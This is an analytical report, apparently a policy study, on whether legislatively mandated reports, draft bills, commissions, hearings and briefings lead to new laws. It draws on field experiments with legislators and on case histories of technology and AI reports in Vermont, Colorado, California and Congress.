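The Massachusetts Legislature's *Section 34* requires a special commission that recommends legislation to include draft bills with its report. Individual proposals often repeat the requirement. For example, the Legislature's *Bill H.1907* would create a ten-member commission of four legislators, an official from the Registry of Motor Vehicles and five private citizens. The commission would have a year to file its results and any draft bills it thought necessary with the clerks of both chambers.

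State agencies can propose legislation in a similar way. A form letter in the Massachusetts Legislature's *House Docket, No. 9* (2015) cites a law under which agencies submit recommendations at the start of a two-year session, with summaries and full drafts attached. The spaces for the agency's name and the list of bills are blank in that copy.

A draft bill should help, since so many auditors' recommendations never make it into a bill. Writing one also forces the report's writers to settle details that a report can leave vague, such as who must comply and what happens if they don't. Any disagreement about those details comes out before the report reaches the legislature.

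But most recommendations may stall because no legislator wants to carry them, rather than because no one has drafted a bill. California legislators who want to carry an auditor's recommendation can already ask the Legislative Counsel to write the bill. A finished draft saves them some time but does little to persuade anyone else. It can also make the proposal easier to attack, because opponents have exact wording to object to.

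The Massachusetts texts require commissions to attach draft bills but don't show what became of the drafts. The Texas sunset process is more encouraging, but it both starts with a bill and has legislators on the commission, so the effects of the two can't be separated. A useful test would compare Massachusetts commissions that attached drafts with commissions on similar subjects that ignored the requirement.

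### Law reform commissions

The strongest case for including a finished bill with a report comes from law reform commissions, permanent bodies that study areas of law and propose improvements. The California Law Revision Commission, created in 1953, publishes a tentative proposal, collects comments from lawyers and other interested groups, and then issues a recommendation with the full text of the proposed law. It reports that the legislature has enacted more than 90% of its recommendations in whole or in part.

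The State Auditor's rate of one in four contrasts sharply with the commission's figure, even though both come from the same legislature. But the commission's figure covers several decades and includes partial enactments, while the auditor's covers only one decade.

With minor exceptions, the commission can study only topics that the legislature has approved, so lawmakers have already agreed that an area of law may need work. An auditor, by contrast, often reports problems to the legislature that some members would prefer to leave alone. One senator and one Assembly member also sit on the commission.

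Many of the commission's projects concern subjects such as probate, evidence and how the legal codes are organized. These can matter a great deal to courts and families, but they seldom divide the political parties or threaten an industry. Lawyers who might object have usually had a chance to comment before the bill is written.

Oregon's commission has a similar agenda. The Oregon Legislative Assembly's *Or. Rev. Stat. § 173.342* requires it to report to the legislature at each regular session in an odd-numbered year, with its recommendations and a list of topics for study. The Oregon Law Commission's *Other Reports* lists five recent proposals, one each on probate, remote attestation and appeals from local courts, and two on limited liability companies. The company law proposal appears as a bill in 2023 and again in 2025, which suggests that the first attempt failed or left work undone,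 and that even a complete draft on a technical subject isn't guaranteed quick success.

The same page describes a more divisive subject, the power of courts to review government actions. A work group submitted a report on a bill about this, along with three alternative views, and the commission adopted none of them. If commissions often decline to endorse proposals their experts disagree about, their enactment rates will mainly measure how often the proposals that were easiest to agree on become law.

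### England's commission and the duty to report

The Law Commission of England and Wales, created in 1965, has a lower success rate than California's commission. Governments have implemented roughly two thirds of its law reform reports in whole or in part. Its reports often include a draft bill, but a backlog of unimplemented reports still built up. Good drafting was not enough, because a bill also needed ministers to find time for it in Parliament.

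The Law Commission Act 2009 put pressure on those ministers. Every year the Lord Chancellor, the minister responsible for the commission, must report to Parliament on which proposals the government has implemented, which it has not, what it plans to do with the rest, and why it has rejected any. Departments also agreed in 2010 to respond in full to each commission report within a year.

It is hard to tell how much ministers' annual reports helped, because other things changed at about the same time. Under the 2010 agreement, the commission takes on a project only if the responsible department says it seriously intends to reform that area of law. The House of Lords also adopted a faster procedure for uncontroversial Law Commission bills. Either change could have raised the implementation rate even if the reports had no effect.

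The overall rate of two thirds can't show whether the act made a difference either. It includes every report since 1965, so an improvement in the past 15 years would barely change it. A better test would compare how many reports from the ten years before the act and the ten years after led to laws within five years. It would also need to account for the department's commitment, which probably keeps out some of the proposals most likely to fail.

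A government that has to respond to a proposal can still decline to act on it. In 2007 the commission made a controversial recommendation to give some unmarried couples financial claims against each other when they separate. In 2011 the government announced that it would not change the law during that Parliament. That public answer was still more than most agencies get from a legislature.

These commissions probably succeed largely because their subjects are technical, and partly because the legislature or government consents to each topic. Their permanent staff may help most with proposals that nobody strongly opposes but nobody else would bother to introduce. A commission can bring back the same bill two years later, when a temporary study group would usually have disbanded.

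Ministers in Britain largely control what Parliament debates, so a law that places a duty on them binds the people who can get a proposal debated. In an American state, committee chairs and legislative leaders hold that power. A similar law there would have to bind the legislature itself, and a later legislature could change or ignore it. California's State Auditor tried publicity instead, publishing a list, since discontinued, of recommendations that lawmakers had not fully carried out.

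### Hearings after a law has passed

A hearing makes legislators spend time on a report and lets them ask the agency about parts they doubt. It also creates a public record that journalists and interest groups can use. When a Maine legislative committee evaluates an agency, a law published by the Maine Legislature requires the committee's final report to set a time when it may check the agency's progress, through written updates or another hearing.

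Committees don't always hold hearings to consider new legislation. *Congressional hearings* (1991), a study published by Virginia Tech, describes hearings as a way to give agency policies legitimacy. A committee can hold one to endorse what an agency is already doing, so counting hearings would overstate how often legislators were considering a change in the law.

Britain's system of post-legislative scrutiny, in which Parliament examines how a law has worked in practice, is a closer equivalent to a report mandate with a named committee. In 2004 a House of Lords committee chaired by the political scientist Philip Norton called for regular reviews. In 2008 the government agreed that departments would send the relevant House of Commons committee a memorandum on most new acts three to five years after they passed. The committee then decides whether to hold an inquiry.

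Most memoranda have not led to a full inquiry, which Thomas Caygill calls a scrutiny gap in *The UK Post-Legislative Scrutiny Gap* (2020). Each memorandum has a due date and goes to a specific committee. This gets it to the right people, but it doesn't oblige them to take it up or give them a reason to choose it over their many other tasks, such as looking into a current scandal.

When a Commons committee publishes a report, the government is expected to reply within two months. No statute enforces this convention, but governments generally follow it. Benton and Russell (2013), in *Assessing the Impact of Parliamentary Oversight Committees*, traced recommendations by seven Commons committees and found that the government accepted about 40%. That figure covers committee work in general, including many requests that need no legislation, so it can't be compared directly with the California auditor's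 25%.

The process worked as intended in the review of the Freedom of Information Act. The Ministry of Justice sent its memorandum in 2011, and the Commons Justice Committee held an inquiry and reported in 2012. The committee thought the act was working well but proposed, among other things, better protection for unfinished research. The government agreed, and Parliament enacted an exemption in 2014. The change was narrow, universities wanted it, and Scotland's law already provided this protection.

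The House of Lords appoints temporary committees to review particular acts, so these reviews don't have to compete with a busy committee's other work. In 2014, one such committee reported that the Mental Capacity Act's rules for depriving people of their liberty in hospitals and care homes were not fit for purpose. The government asked the Law Commission to design a replacement. The commission delivered a report and a draft bill in 2017, and Parliament passed an amended version of the bill in 2019.

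That chain included a dedicated committee, a government response, a permanent law reform body and a finished draft, and it still took five years. In April 2023 the government postponed the new system beyond the end of that Parliament, leaving the old rules in force. Even so, anyone counting enacted recommendations would record the review as a success.

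## Field experiments on whether information changes what legislators do

Naming a committee, holding a hearing or attaching a draft bill can help only if legislators act differently when they learn more about a subject. Several research teams have tested this by randomly choosing which politicians receive information. Random choice largely solves the problem of knowing what caused a change, because the two groups start out alike on average and any later difference probably comes from the information. None of these trials used a report that an agency had to send by law, so they test the assumption behind report mandates but not the mandates themselves.

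### Briefings in a state legislature

*Legislating while Learning* (Zelizer 2018) reports the most relevant experiment, which took place in the lower house of an unnamed state. Zelizer was an intern there for the Veterans Caucus, a bipartisan group with no formal powers. The experiment covered 76 of the 99 representatives and 16 bills about veterans. For each representative, Zelizer picked four of the bills at random and explained them in a private meeting, using a short summary of the current law, the problem, the proposed change and the cost. All 76 agreed to meet, and Zelizer briefed 74 of them in person.

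The main outcome was cosponsorship, or publicly signing on to a colleague's bill. Legislators cosponsored 13.5% of the bills on which Zelizer had briefed them and 8.1% of the others, a difference of 5.4 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval, a range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, was 1.1 to 9.6 points.

If staff briefed 100 legislators on a bill, 13 or 14 would cosponsor it, compared with eight without a briefing. That is about five more cosponsors, although the true increase could be as low as one or as high as ten. Each meeting covered four bills, so Zelizer's briefings produced about one extra cosponsorship for every five meetings.

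The briefings had the most effect on legislators who often cosponsored the same sponsor's other bills, and little or no effect on those who rarely did. If a legislature orders a report because a proposal lacks votes, as David Chiu described, such a briefing seems unlikely to win over the proposal's opponents.

One bill contained a serious drafting error, which the briefings criticized. The sponsor corrected the error before the floor vote, and 93% of the legislators without a briefing on the bill voted for it. Support was about 17 points lower among those with a briefing. Zelizer takes this as a sign that legislators care about a bill's quality, but some may have been acting on outdated criticism. Zelizer also singled out this bill after the fact, so this result is weaker evidence than the main result.

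Information also spread between colleagues. Zelizer combined this experiment with a second one and looked at legislators who had not received a briefing on a bill but shared an office with someone who had. The effect on them was nearly 80% as large as that of a direct briefing.

In another experiment, a caucus of first-term members from both parties discussed randomly chosen bills at its meetings. Discussion increased cosponsorship and votes for the bills, especially among members outside the sponsor's party. This gives some support for holding hearings on reports, though a caucus meeting is less formal and less public than a hearing.

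### The same information from a different person

*The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, 2023) reported a follow-up in the same legislature a year later, with 81 legislators and 16 veterans bills. Some legislators met the caucus staffer. Others got the same information from a disabled veteran who campaigned on these issues and already knew many members. A third group met neither.

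Legislators cosponsored 26.7% of the bills the staffer explained, 13.5% of those the advocate explained and 16.3% of the rest. But by chance the staffer explained two popular bills unusually often. After the researchers adjusted for this, the staffer's effect fell to 4.0 percentage points (standard error 3.1) and the advocate's was −1.2 points (standard error 2.1), neither reliably different from zero.

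Camp and colleagues conclude that the information worked when it came from the staffer but not when it came from the advocate. The staffer's effect of 4.0 points is close to the effect in the first experiment, which makes it more believable that the effect is real. But the adjusted estimates are too imprecise to show that the staffer had a larger effect than the advocate. The same staffer gave the briefings in both years, so another person might get quite different results.

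The other three experiments took place in a northeastern state with a full-time legislature, and all found no effect. In two of them, a college's lobbyist asked more than 200 legislators to tweet their support for two education programs in the state budget. For each legislator, the lobbyist attached a one-page research report on one of the two programs, chosen at random. In the first year, legislators tweeted support in 1.4% of cases with the report and 2.9% without it. The next year, when the lobbyist also mailed paper copies, the figures were 2.4% and 3.4%.

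In the last experiment, the president of a trade association emailed roughly half of 196 legislators about student aid. None of the legislators, whether emailed or not, tweeted support.

The two experiments with the college lobbyist make it unlikely that the reports raised the share of supportive tweets by more than about 2.5 points. But tweets are a poor measure of what legislators do. In reply to the lobbying, one legislator said they supported the program and were talking to the chair of the higher education committee. Talking to the chair could matter more than a tweet, but it would not count as an effect in these experiments.

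### Policy briefs sent by email

Agencies usually send a document rather than a person, so trials of written briefs come closer to what happens to most reports. In *Partisan differences in the effects of economic evidence and local data*, Purtle, Nelson and colleagues (2022) emailed 6,509 state legislators a link to a one-page brief on child maltreatment and its effects on mental health. In the first round, 18.7% opened the email and 3.2% clicked through to the brief. Sixteen legislators, or 0.3%, asked for the free consultation the email offered. The true open and click rates may be somewhat higher, because some email systems block tracking.

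Every legislator in the trial received a brief, so the trial could test only the effect of the brief's content. Some versions used national figures, some used figures for the legislator's own state, and some added the economic cost to the state. The first email was opened by 22.8% of legislators sent the version with the economic cost and 18.5% of those sent the version with national figures. But the researchers had assigned whole states to each version, and the difference was no longer statistically significant once they accounted for this. No version led more legislators to click on the brief.

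These results are discouraging for California, where legislators now have to ask for the full report. At a request rate of 3.2%, about four of the state's 120 legislators would ask. A state department would probably get more requests than a university researcher whom most recipients had never met, and four readers could be enough if one of them chaired the relevant committee.

A more intensive email campaign had a positive result. In *SciComm Optimizer for Policy Engagement*, Scott, Collier and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned 3,034 members of state health committees to receive up to 75 emails during the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic, and another 1,016 to receive none. The emails linked to short fact sheets on subjects that legislative staff had been asking about, and legislators could reply directly to the researcher who wrote each one.

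Legislators who got the emails wrote 24% more social media posts that used research language about COVID-19, with a confidence interval from 4% to 48%. That is about one extra post for every four legislators over 16 months. The researchers identified these posts by searching for key phrases and did not check whether the posts were accurate. They did not measure effects on bills or votes.

### Matching congressional offices with researchers

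In *Lawmakers' Use of Scientific Evidence Can Be Improved*, Crowley, Scott and colleagues looked at bills. They randomly assigned 96 congressional offices either to a program that connected them with researchers or to a control group that received only publicly available resources. In the program, a policy associate first asked each office what it needed to know about children and families. The program then matched the office with researchers in that field and arranged meetings. Afterward, the researchers could write fact sheets, testify or comment on the wording of bills.

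Over six months, the 96 offices introduced 405 bills on children and families, and 108 of them contained language about research. The article reports that 23.3% more of the offices in the program introduced at least one such bill. This could mean percentage points or a relative increase. About 65% of all offices introduced one, so if the groups were equal in size, the rates would be roughly 77% and 54% under the first reading, or 72% and 58% under the second. The main text gives no confidence interval for the difference.

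The definition of research language was also broad. A bill counted if it cited a scientific finding, and it could also count if it called for a new study. The program may therefore have led some offices to order more research rather than use existing research, and some of the bills counted as successes may themselves have required reports.

The program did not make offices more likely to introduce a bill on children and families. It wasn't designed to, and 92% of the offices introduced one anyway, which left little room for an increase. The trial therefore can't show whether expert advice leads to bills that nobody would otherwise have written. That would be the most useful thing to know, since many auditors' recommendations fail because nobody introduces a bill.

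### Mayors who can act alone

The strongest evidence that information changes actual policy comes from Brazil. Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021), in *How Research Affects Policy*, studied 1,818 mayors at a convention for those about to begin a term. They randomly invited 881 to a 45-minute session on research showing that reminder letters persuade more people to pay their taxes, and 37.9% of those invited attended.

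Between 15 and 24 months later, interviewers who didn't know which mayors were in which group phoned the municipalities. In the control group, 31.7% of respondents said their municipality used reminders. Attending the session raised this by an estimated 10.3 percentage points. The standard error was 5.3 points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from just below zero to almost 21 points. Tax officials gave similar answers to mayors, which makes it less likely that mayors were saying what the researchers wanted to hear.

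The effect per invitation is smaller, because only about 38 of every 100 invited mayors attended. For every 100 invitations, about four more municipalities adopted the letters than would have otherwise.

A Brazilian mayor, unlike a legislator, can adopt a policy like this alone. The researchers also chose a policy that was cheap, easy to carry out and likely to bring in money. They acknowledge that a recommendation without any research might have worked as well. If so, agency reports might also be effective, since they often contain advice but no trials.

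In a separate experiment, Hjort and colleagues offered 764 municipal officials the results of studies on early childhood programs. Officials gave up lottery tickets worth about $36 on average to see a result. They then moved their estimates of the program's effect about 30% of the way toward the study's finding, though roughly a quarter did not change their estimates.

Politicians want some kinds of information more than others. *Understanding and Reducing Bias among Political and Social Elites* (Kalla 2018) found that most state legislators were not interested in learning what the public thought.

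### What a mandated report lacks

| Information | Contact | Timing | Sender |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zelizer's briefings | Private meeting | While the bills were pending | Staffer for a caucus of both parties |
| Purtle and colleagues' brief | Two emails | Not linked to a particular bill | University researcher |
| Scott and colleagues' fact sheets | Up to 75 emails, with replies | When staff were asking about the subject | University researchers |
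| Crowley and colleagues' program | Repeated meetings | After the office said what it needed | Researchers and a policy associate |
| Hjort and colleagues' session | Talk with questions | Just before a new term | Mayors' own association, with universities |
| Typical mandated report | Often none | On a date in the statute, or late | The agency responsible for the subject |

Most of the successful treatments involved personal contact, and they were also short, well timed and from a source politicians had reason to trust. The trials changed these features together, so they can't show which mattered. Personal contact was evidently not always enough, since the veterans' advocate met legislators face to face and had no detectable effect. Brevity was not enough either, because hardly anyone clicked on Purtle and colleagues' one-page brief.

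A mandated report could still have most of these advantages if someone in the legislature supplied them. For example, staff of the committee that receives California's annual report on the SB 53 definitions could summarize it in one page and explain it to members while a related bill was pending. If this had the same effect as the briefings Zelizer studied, which added one cosponsor for every 20 members briefed on a bill, it would be worthwhile for a bill that needed a few more supporters.

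However, bills with more cosponsors do not necessarily become law. Ten of the 16 bills in Zelizer's first experiment never reached a floor vote, typically because of their cost rather than because legislators disliked them. The subject was also unusually easy, because everyone wanted to appear to support veterans and none of the state's 579 registered lobbyists represented veterans' groups. Legislators considering a change to the SB 53 definitions would probably also hear from AI developers with their own experts, so a staff briefing might have less influence.

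A legislature could test mandated reports directly by randomly choosing which ones its staff summarize and present to the receiving committee. The test would have to be large because so few reports lead to laws. If briefings doubled the invented rate of 2.2% from the first section, researchers would need roughly 1,000 reports in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. California agencies owe roughly 1,000 reports a year, so a test there would take about two years. A test that counted hearings or new bills would need fewer reports, since both are more common than new laws.

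## Case histories of technology reports that did and did not lead to laws

Following real reports through a legislature gives more direct evidence than the field experiments do. Six cases from Vermont, Colorado, California and Congress had very different results. One Vermont report led to a law in about five months. California's two inventories of automated decision systems had led to no laws by July 2026, and the more informative one came out a month after a bill on the subject had died.

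### Data brokers in Vermont

Data brokers are companies that collect and sell information about people who are not their customers. In 2017 the Vermont legislature ordered a study of what the state could do about them. A working group led by the Attorney General's office and the Department of Financial Regulation reported that December. Vermont Public's *Report Recommends Greater State Regulation of Data Brokers* (2017) describes one of the group's proposals, a ban on the fees people paid to freeze their credit reports. A freeze makes it harder for a thief to open an account in someone else's name.

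The report arrived just before the 2018 session. On the first day, the House Commerce and Economic Development Committee went through the report's six recommendations, and its chair, Bill Botzow, called the issue a priority, according to VTDigger. Legislators had ordered the study before the credit bureau Equifax disclosed a huge data breach in September 2017, but the breach probably made the report harder to ignore.

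The Attorney General's staff stayed involved after filing the report. The Vermont General Assembly's *H.764 (Act 171)* (2018), the official record of the bill, lists an assistant attorney general as a witness before the House Judiciary Committee on January 30, alongside the lawyer from the legislature's drafting office. Botzow presented the bill to another committee the next day. The bill became law on May 22, 2018, without the governor's signature.

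Attorney General TJ Donovan said the report had given legislators a set of options, including parts of the new law, according to VermontBiz's *Vermont AG hails new data broker law*. Donovan had a reason to claim credit for his office's work, but the committee's review on the first day and the testimony that followed make his claim believable.

Even in this case, counting the enacted recommendations overstates the report's effect. Two days after Vermont's law passed, the President signed a federal law that made credit freezes free nationwide, so Vermonters would have got free freezes that year without the report. The requirement for data brokers to register with the state had no federal equivalent, so it is better evidence that the report mattered.

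The data broker law also required the Attorney General to study whether Vermont should expand its privacy policies in other ways. That second report, released in December 2018, recommended new protections for children who use educational technology at school and a statewide officer to oversee how the government handles personal information (VTDigger, 2018). Vermont passed student privacy protections in 2020. The same office wrote both reports for the same legislature, but the second took more than a year to lead to a law. One plausible reason is that no scandal on the scale of Equifax came just before it.

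### Vermont's AI task force

In the same session as the data broker law, Vermont created a task force on artificial intelligence. The task force reported in January 2020 and recommended, among other things, a permanent AI commission and a code of ethics. Vermont did not pass its AI law until 2022. The law set up an AI division within the state's technology agency and an advisory council that resembles the proposed commission.

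The pandemic reached Vermont two months after the task force reported, which probably explains part of the delay. Artificial intelligence was also a much broader subject than data brokers. It covered nearly every industry, so it was harder for legislators to see which companies a bill would apply to and what those companies would have to do. Few voters in 2020 were asking for a law about it.

The 2022 law mostly concerned the state's own use of AI. It was a modest success for the task force, since a new office and an advisory council impose few costs on private companies, though it would count as a failure under Tama's two-year limit.

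### Colorado's AI task force

Colorado passed its AI law before studying it. The Colorado AI Act of 2024 is meant to prevent discrimination by AI systems that help make important decisions, such as whom to hire or lend to. Fisher Phillips' *Colorado's AI Task Force Warns of Compliance Challenges* recounts that Governor Jared Polis signed the act on May 17, 2024, but urged legislators to refine its main definitions and compliance rules before its February 2026 effective date.

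The Colorado General Assembly created the Artificial Intelligence Impact Task Force in *House Bill 24-1468* (2024). The task force had to send its report to the Joint Technology Committee and the governor's office by February 1, 2025, according to Plural Policy's *HB 24-1468*. The task force's *Report and Recommendations* (2025) lists Senator Robert Rodriguez as chair and Representative Brianna Titone as vice chair. Both had sponsored the bill.

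The task force seemed well designed. It had a firm deadline and a named committee, the governor wanted changes, and the two legislators in charge could introduce a bill. It finished more or less on time, holding its last meeting on January 31 and publishing its report by the following Monday.

The Colorado task force's main recommendation, however, was that policymakers and interest groups keep talking, as Privacy Daily's *Colo. AI Task Force Seeks More Time on Thorny Issues* (2025) reported. The members had split into a technology industry group and a public interest group, and Byte Back's *Colorado AI Impact Task Force Holds Final Hearing* found that they agreed on little. Industry groups thought the act was too rigid and vague, while consumer advocates thought it was too weak, according to Baker Donelson's *The Colorado AI Act Shuffle*.

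The Colorado AI Impact Task Force's *Final Recommendations* (2025), a draft dated January 30, gave a more hopeful account of the task force's work, describing many issues on which members could reach consensus or an acceptable compromise. Members could still have disagreed deeply about who should be liable and for what if these issues were mostly small clarifications.

Later that spring, Rodriguez introduced a bill to revise the act, but it failed. At a special session in August 2025, the legislature delayed the act's start to June 30, 2026, and did not change its requirements. This was the first law to follow the report, which had come out more than six months earlier, and it gave the two sides more time for the talks that the task force had recommended.

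The governor's objections and the approaching start date would probably have led to a delay anyway. The report may have made a delay slightly more likely, because it confirmed that nobody had an agreed replacement ready. A panel that includes the main opponents can tell a legislature where a compromise might be possible. But if those opponents can't settle their differences, the legislature is left with the same dispute.

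### The National Security Commission on AI

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) in the defense act that the President signed on August 13, 2018. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Defense Authorization Act Creates New "Commission on AI"* (2018) described a six-month deadline for its report. The commission approved its final report in March 2021, more than two and a half years after the act.

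NSCAI sent Congress proposals before then. Its *First Quarter Recommendations* (2020), published that March, covered six subjects, including research spending, the Pentagon's use of AI, the government's workforce and computer hardware. One appendix set out the funding and another contained legislative language, so congressional staff could copy a proposal into a bill.

The annual defense authorization act was well suited to enacting a commission's AI proposals because Congress didn't have to find time for a separate AI bill. Congress has passed the act every year for decades, and the armed services committees expect to add many provisions to it. When President Trump vetoed the act for fiscal year 2021 over issues unrelated to AI, Congress overrode the veto.

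Congress had already put several recommendations from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence into the latest defense act by the time the commission approved its final report, according to Defense Daily's *AI Commission Approves Final Report To White House, Congress*. Defense Daily's *NSCAI To Spend Next Six Months Helping Implement Recommendations From Final Report* described what the commission planned for its remaining six months or so. Its executive director, Yll Bajraktari, said the commissioners would concentrate on getting specific proposals into the next defense act. Agencies that file routine reports rarely have staff whose only remaining job is to get the recommendations enacted.

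To calculate an enactment rate instead of saying that "several" of the commission's proposals became law, researchers would have to list every proposal that needed legislation, compare each one with the text of later laws, and set a rule for counting proposals that Congress adopted only in part. The commission's draft text would make this comparison easier than usual, since copied wording is good evidence of where a provision came from.

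Even if a law copied the commission's wording, Congress might have passed it without the commission. NSCAI's *Final Report* describes members of Congress and their staff working closely with the commission throughout. Some proposals may have come from those members and staff, and the commission's endorsement may have helped persuade other members to support them. Much of the commission's advice also called for more government funding or staff, which few companies had reason to lobby against.

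### California's inventory of automated decision systems

The closest precedent for the SB 53 report on definitions is a report that the same department, California's Department of Technology, already writes for the legislature. AB 302, a 2023 law, requires the department to list the high-risk automated decision systems that state agencies use, buy or develop. These systems assist or replace human judgment in decisions with a legal or similarly significant effect, such as decisions about housing, jobs, education, health care or criminal justice. Even a statistical formula that produces a risk score can qualify.

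The bill requiring the list passed the Assembly 80 to 0 and the Senate 39 to 0, according to LegiScan's *CA AB302* (2023). An early analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *AB 302* (2023), called the list a "much needed inventory" and mentioned growing research on bias in such systems.

California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 302* (2023) has several features that should make a report more useful. The department must report by January 1 each year, starting in 2025, to the Senate Governmental Organization Committee and the Assembly's privacy committee. For each system, it must describe the decisions involved, the alternatives, any research on how well the system works, the personal data the system uses and any measures to reduce the risks. The duty ends in 2029 under section 10231.5.

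AB 302 was meant to show legislators what the state was using before they regulated it further, according to the California Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB 1248* (2026). An accurate inventory was therefore supposed to be the first step toward a law, though AB 302 doesn't call for the department to recommend new laws.

### An inventory with nothing in it

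For the first inventory, the department emailed the definition and a form to 204 agencies, then sent weekly reminders. It received answers from 198 agencies (97%). In January 2025, the department told the legislature that none of them had reported a high-risk system (California Department of Technology, 2025).

The report's result was hard to believe because it omitted scoring tools used by two departments, as CalMatters (2025) pointed out in May, four months after the report was published. The corrections department gives most people in prison a score for their risk of committing another crime, and one of its tools, COMPAS, has been accused of racial bias. The employment department paused unemployment benefits for 1.1 million people during the holidays at the end of 2020 after software from Thomson Reuters scored their claims for fraud. About 600,000 of those claims turned out to be legitimate.

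Jonathan Porat, the state's chief technology officer, told CalMatters that the department knew only what the agencies had reported, and that agencies had to interpret the law themselves. Each agency's technology staff therefore had to decide whether their own systems were "high-risk". Some may have read the definition narrowly in good faith, but the label would bring more paperwork and public attention, which gave others a reason not to look closely.

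The department published this report in the month it was due, and nearly every agency had replied, so it would be a success in a count of filed reports. But a legislator who relied on it would have known less about the state's systems than a newspaper reader.

The empty inventory still influenced debates in the legislature. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan had proposed requiring risk assessments for algorithms that make consequential decisions, and legislative staff estimated that this could cost the state hundreds of millions of dollars a year. If agencies had no such systems, it was unclear what they would spend the money on. LAist described the same contradiction in the 2025 dispute over Bauer-Kahan's next bill, AB 1018. The mistaken finding may have helped supporters of regulation by casting doubt on the cost estimates that opponents cited.

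### The corrected inventory

The second inventory was much better. The California Department of Technology's *High-Risk Automated Decision System Inventory* (2026) covers 182 agencies. Of these, 175 submitted surveys and seven got exceptions. Department staff checked whether the answers were complete, asked follow-up questions, and met with agencies that had reported a system. They asked, for example, whether the agency had switched on the automated features and whether its staff acted on the output immediately or used it in a longer review.

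The inventory lists six systems in use. The corrections department uses three, including COMPAS. The California State University uses two, one to watch for cheating during online exams and one to detect AI-written text. The sixth is the Thomson Reuters fraud software at the employment department. A year earlier, the department had refused to tell CalMatters whether it still used the algorithm. The inventory also lists a cannabis packaging checker under development and a trial of AI for screening job applicants, which the university had ended.

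Six agencies reported seven other systems, then withdrew them after deciding that they didn't meet the definition. The technology department agreed with all seven withdrawals. The systems included software that the Department of Finance uses to analyze bills and a science museum's security cameras, which had their automated features switched off. The withdrawals look reasonable, but agencies made the final decision, and the technology department's checks concentrated on systems that agencies had reported, so an agency that reported nothing could more easily escape scrutiny.

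The entries contain details that a legislator could use to write a bill. People in prison who want to appeal an automated risk score have to go to the county that supplied their criminal record, because the corrections department cannot change the score. In its own entry on AI detection, the university acknowledges research showing false positives, especially for students who are not native English speakers. For the cannabis packaging checker, the agency did no research beyond comparing products on the market.

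The department attributed the longer list to a more thorough review, according to KPBS's *California admits using high-risk AI* (2026). Press coverage of the first inventory probably contributed too. Journalists acted as the fire alarm in McCubbins and Schwartz's theory, raising the alarm about the report itself. Several of the systems were not new. The state's prisons, for example, had been using COMPAS for at least a decade.

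### Why no law had followed by July 2026

The second inventory was due on January 1, 2026, but the department released it on June 12, more than five months late, according to Stocktonia (2026). The legislature considered a bill on the same subject during the delay.

That bill, SB 1248 by Senator Christopher Cabaldon, would have stopped state agencies from denying someone a benefit or license solely because of an automated system's output. It would also have required a person to review any output that pointed toward a denial. The Senate Governmental Organization Committee, one of the two committees that receive the inventory, approved it 13 to 0. Public employee unions opposed it.

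When the Senate's privacy committee took up SB 1248 in April, its staff could cite only the first inventory of automated decision systems (ADS). They noted, with some skepticism, that more than 200 agencies had reported no high-risk systems "despite the explosion of ADS deployment across the nation." CalMatters' *SB 1248* (2026) records that a committee held the bill on May 14, and KPBS reported that it died in the appropriations process. A later inventory, which would have given the bill's supporters six real examples, came out 29 days after the bill was held.

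SB 1248 might have failed even if the inventory had been filed on time. The unions would still have opposed it, and bills can fail in appropriations because of their cost. But because the inventory was late, we can't know whether it would have helped, and the same is true of the Highway Patrol's late report on agricultural vehicles.

Cabaldon also carried SB 719, which would have continued the inventories until 2032. California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 719* (2026) quoted the finding of no high-risk systems but argued for continued oversight because agencies would soon adopt such systems. Two Senate committees approved the bill with no votes against it. It had no registered supporters or opponents.

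In June, the Assembly's privacy committee, the other named recipient of the inventory, replaced the contents of SB 719 with unrelated provisions. California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 719* (2026) describes the new version, which gave carmakers more time to let drivers switch off remote tracking of their vehicles. Part of that requirement would have taken effect on July 1 under an existing law. The revised bill became law on June 30, according to CalMatters' *SB 719* (2026).

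Carmakers and car dealers had asked for relief from a duty that was only weeks away. The inventory would not expire for another two and a half years, so dropping the extension had no immediate effect. The legislature can still extend the inventory before 2029 if someone introduces another bill.

The same Assembly committee did try to use the inventory. California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1106* (2026), an analysis for a July 1 hearing, proposed that the inventory also cover agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out tasks in several steps with little human direction. This would give legislators more information about state agencies without restricting what the agencies do.

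AB 1018 would affect developers and users of automated systems more directly, and by August 30, 2026, it had reached the stage before a Senate floor vote, according to CalMatters' *AB 1018* (2026). Bauer-Kahan had proposed similar rules in 2024, before the first inventory appeared, so the inventories can't have prompted the bill and at most gave an existing campaign more evidence.

Although its inventory was late, the California Department of Technology lists 12 reports to the legislature on its website for 2024 and another 12 for 2025, which suggests it will file the SB 53 report too. Its record on AB 302 raises more doubt about whether the report will arrive before legislators decide on that year's bills, and whether the department will carefully check what others tell it.

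### The governor's report on frontier AI

The governor's experts published the California Report on Frontier AI Policy in June 2025, though no statute required it. SB 53 contains unusually direct evidence of the report's influence. AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), an archived copy of the law, opens with a list of findings. One credits the experts' working group with recommending "sound principles for policy in artificial intelligence." Another cites the report and testimony at legislative hearings as evidence that advances in AI could pose catastrophic risks.

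Several other findings in SB 53 repeat the report's principles almost word for word, with one notable omission. The experts had named whistleblower protections, third-party evaluations and sharing information with the public as important ways to increase transparency. The matching finding leaves out third-party evaluations. By then, the bill's supporters had also dropped a requirement for independent audits, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. SB 53 only requires large developers to describe how they use outside evaluators.

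When a bill's findings cite a report, legislators have probably read it, but the citation can make the report seem more important than it was. Senator Wiener introduced SB 53 on January 7, 2025, five months before the final report came out. Citing the report was also a sensible way to win over a governor who had vetoed the previous bill.

The report may have mattered most by making a second veto harder to explain, because experts chosen by the governor had recommended more transparency. SB 53 became law on September 29, 2025, about three months after the report. A mandated report, by contrast, goes to the legislature, and the governor may have no particular interest in what it recommends.

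### Comparing the cases

The table compares the five cases with the most detailed records.

| Case | Timing of the report | Help with drafting | Sponsor or ally | Public pressure | Organized opposition | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vermont data brokers | Just before the session | Attorney General's lawyer testified on the bill | Chair of a House committee | Equifax breach | Too weak to stop the bill | Law in about five months |
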